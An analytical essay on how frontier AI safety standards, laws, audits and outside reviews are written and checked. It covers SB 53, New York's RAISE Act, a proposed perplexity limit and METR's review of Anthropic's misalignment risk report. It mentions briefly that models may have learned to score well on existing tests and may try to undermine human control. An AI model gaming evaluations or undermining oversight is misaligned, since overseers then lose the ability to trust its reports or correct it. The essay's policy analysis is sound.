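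Private certification schemes are the newest candidates. Some check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including Anthropic, which announced its certificate in January 2025. Others write their own rules, such as the AI Underwriting Company, which links its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents to insurance. An insurer loses money when a certified customer has an accident, so it has a better reason to be strict than a certifier that only collects fees. But its loss stops at the policy limit, so an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses as much from a $50 million accident as from a $50 billion one.

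### Six questions to ask, in order

The questions run from the ones a reader can answer in minutes to those that need access to the developer.

1. Who wrote the text, and who paid them? Look for names, employers and a source of money that no developer can withdraw.
2. What do the authors stand to gain? Developers gain from loose limits, but evaluators also gain from a rule that requires evaluators.
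3. Did the authors answer comments? Pick the strongest objections and see whether the replies deal with them.
4. Can outsiders test the requirements? Two teams with the same information should reach the same verdict.
5. Why would a developer follow it when doing so costs money?
6. Who checks, and can the developer replace the checker?

Testability deserves the most weight, because outsiders cannot check compliance with a requirement that nobody can test. Under British government guidance that Pistillo quotes, thresholds should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. The European Commission judges draft harmonised standards by a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under that checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests.

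The Commission's checklist also calls for requirements about the product, not the company's competence or resources. That works for a lift or a toy but suits frontier AI badly, because a model can do harm inside the company before there is any product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue instead that auditors should examine a developer's security, decision-making and internal use of models as well as the models it sells.

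Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* offers a simpler test, which is whether a regulator can use the rule to judge compliance "against something other than the provider's own choices". Most developers' frameworks fail this test because they are built around the developer's own choices.

The table applies the six questions to three of the candidates. The marks are judgements, and another reader might mark some of them one step higher or lower.

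| Question | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | NIST's Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and funding | Poor: Anthropic writes it and pays for it. | Good: public officials wrote it, with a public working group of more than 2,500 people. | Fair: national bodies vote on the text, but employers pay for most of the experts' time. |
| Interests | Poor: the company profits from the models it limits and can change the thresholds. | Fair: NIST sells no AI, but in 2025 the White House told it to remove topics such as misinformation from the parent framework. | Fair: companies that will use the standard help to write it, and a Microsoft employee edited it. |
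| Comments answered | Poor: Anthropic consults experts but holds no public comment round. | Fair: the list of actions halved after comments, but readers cannot trace each change. | Fair: the committee answers national bodies' comments in a log that the public cannot see. |
| Testable requirements | Fair: METR could question whether a model had crossed a threshold but could not settle it. | Poor: it suggests actions and sets no pass mark. | Fair: an auditor can check that a process exists, but the company sets its own risk criteria. |
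| Reason to adopt | Fair: California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. | Fair: it supports a legal defence in Texas. | Fair: business customers ask for the certificate, but it earns no presumption of conformity in the EU. |
| Outside checks | Fair: METR reviews the company's risk reports, on terms that Anthropic has to accept. | Poor: nobody certifies compliance. | Fair: accredited certifiers check the management system, but the company pays them and they do not test models. |

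Of the three documents, only the one written by developers sets thresholds for frontier dangers, though it rates lowest on authorship. Setting those thresholds is the difficult part, and the people with the best claim to write a standard have so far left it out.

### American laws that leave the standard open

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name specific standards or practices, so a developer could cite the NIST profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and a Frontier Model Forum report, and explain in its own words how it uses them.

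No agency approves the framework in advance. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that publishes no framework, breaks its own or makes materially false statements about following it. The developer therefore decides first what counts as best practice, and a judge might decide again some years later. The judge would need evidence of an industry consensus, and the obvious source is the Forum, whose members are the companies the law regulates.

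Just Security describes this pattern across AI regulation, in which a law uses general language, nobody publishes a specification, and the provider's own documents become the working meaning of the rule. Its example of the harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published standard for an acceptable error rate to force a correction. By contrast, US federal agencies published guidelines on hiring discrimination in 1978 that covered how to compare groups' pass rates, how large a gap counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. Those guidelines fit AI hiring tools poorly now, but they gave employers and courts a standard for paper tests that no employer had written.

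New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act to follow the Californian law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers above the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine up to 3%. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, so a public official could say what counts as adequate practice before a dispute reaches court.

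Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will then have to decide what counts as compliance, and they will need criteria for doing so. If they use each developer's own framework, companies that promise less will pass more easily, so the law would reward modest promises unless somebody writes a common standard before the first audits.

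### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common basis for comparing their models. A developer measures it after pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text, and before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

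Suppose a test text has N word fragments and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th fragment. The loss is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next jump in ability at 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.0.

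On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on the idea. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman recommended perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

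The measure is attractive because it is a single number that developers already track, and it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR staff member calls it much better than a limit on computing power alone, because a large part of recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently, but is unsure that it is the right measure for slowing development down.

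Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that a limit based on loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. His best example, given in the Rupture Brief, is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. The difference comes from training done after the developer measures loss.

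Developers could game the limit without fraud. If it were 0.70, a developer could stop pretraining at 0.71, spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning and comply, while building a more capable model than one pretrained to 0.69 with little further training. Kaplan warns that heavier reliance on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". A developer could also choose an easier test text, since repetitive code is simpler to predict. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so even accurately reported scores are not comparable.

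An independent body could fix the comparison by keeping a secret test text and measuring every model on it. It would have to score models per character, because developers divide text into fragments differently. It would also have to replace the text before it leaked into training data. Developers could still move their effort into reinforcement learning, so a workable limit would also need tests of the finished model. Kaplan's post also calls for evaluators who work inside the companies and for independent testers. He suggests that scrutiny by regulators might deter gaming.

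Neither company is neutral, since each would prefer limits that fit its own way of building models. Still, the exchange compares well with a committee's comment round. OpenAI published its data, a competitor published a reasoned objection with its own data 12 days later, and anyone could read both. But the people the limits would affect had no formal part in the exchange.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

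Anthropic's August report offers a test of outside review. In it, Anthropic argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

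In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

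A safety argument that relies on limited capability stops holding as capability grows, and by METR's own measure that takes months. A standard should therefore require a developer to state which part of its safety case the conclusion depends on and at what point that part will fail. If a report only concludes "low risk", a regulator won't know when to look again.

The researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its argument held together but not whether its facts were true. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. For the November assessment of AI research, METR had far more access and so learned more, but it could show readers less because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

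In September, Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

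METR's review is some evidence against the charge of capture, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its client's main safety argument inadequate. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR could publish its opinion but could not make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic could choose another reviewer next time. Anthropic partly addresses this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Using several organisations makes it harder to silence one, but Anthropic still chooses them and can end the arrangement.

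### Audits, and who audits the auditors

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to AI auditing can do harm. They say that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", that external audits need more credible standards than those industry writes for itself, and that fixed regulations go out of date. They propose a permanent board, modelled on bodies in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting, that would keep revising the rules for auditing AI systems with continuing input from the people affected.

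Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to confidential information. They grade audits by four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and level 4 would rule out significant deception by the company. The October review of Anthropic's report relied on the company's own account, so it would rank near the bottom of this scale.

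The paper's proposed rules on independence would have helped in several cases that other standards bodies handled badly. Auditors would disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, as merchants could with PCI scanners. Findings would lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer held. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which could win work from such audits. These staff know what an evaluator needs, but they should not be the only people to decide how much auditing the law requires.

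The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created after the Enron scandal. Government would have final approval over the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The accounting board's inspections show why such a body is useful, but also that poor audits can persist under it. Its staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for some part of its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the board had existed for two decades, in a profession with long-settled rules for what a company's accounts should contain.

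In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI safety is premature, because developers do not make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Models may also have learned to do well on existing tests. She argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement, and asks developers to publish their evidence about risk.

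Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication cannot be enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. The disagreement depends on how much of the evidence is dangerous to release. Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the information could speed up competitors. That matters, but it is a different concern from helping a terrorist, and an independent body could weigh it differently from the company.

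Auditors could start by checking claims that can already be verified, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported, whether its monitors cover the share of AI agents it claims, and whether any one person can copy a model's weights without someone else's involvement. Statements about the overall risk of losing control of AI are expert opinions for now. An auditor who signs one should explain the reasoning and name the evidence that would change it, and the developer should have to publish any dissent among its auditors. Calling such an opinion an audit would give it the authority of a financial audit without the settled rules that accountants rely on.

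### Can a standard move the leading developers?

Sceptics object that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else. The leading companies build the most dangerous models, and they already do what the standard requires, often because they wrote it. A demanding standard might even slow the careful companies and let a careless one take the lead.

The objection holds for most of the candidates. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST profile collect what well-run companies already do, and a law that refers to industry consensus cannot require more than the industry has agreed to. Spreading good practice still has some value, because the number of companies that can build highly capable models keeps growing and newcomers may have no real safety team.

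It is weaker where competition holds the leaders back. Let b be what a precaution is worth to a developer in avoided accidents, c its cost, and ℓ the business the developer would lose to rivals that skip it. A developer acting alone takes the precaution only if b > c + ℓ. If everyone must take it, the developer benefits whenever b > c. If b is $300 million, c is $200 million and ℓ is $250 million, the developer loses $150 million by acting alone and gains $100 million under a common rule. OpenAI's leaders say they are in roughly this position. They paused training of their most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and now want shared limits.

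The same arithmetic gives two conditions for the rule to work. First, developers must be able to trust the checks on one another, because a rival that secretly skipped the precaution would save c and might still win business. Second, enough of the harm must fall on the developers themselves. If most of it would fall on outsiders, b might be only $100 million, and no voluntary standard would be enough, however many competitors joined. A law would have to make the precaution compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears to accept this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposes for legislation, which include required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators.

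Leading developers who ask for regulation may also want rules that they can meet and their challengers cannot, so their request for a rule doesn't show whether it is good. It is more telling if a standard contains a requirement that the leaders opposed and then had to accept. The clearest example so far in frontier AI is the EU Code's rule on outside evaluators, which Google criticised before signing the Code.
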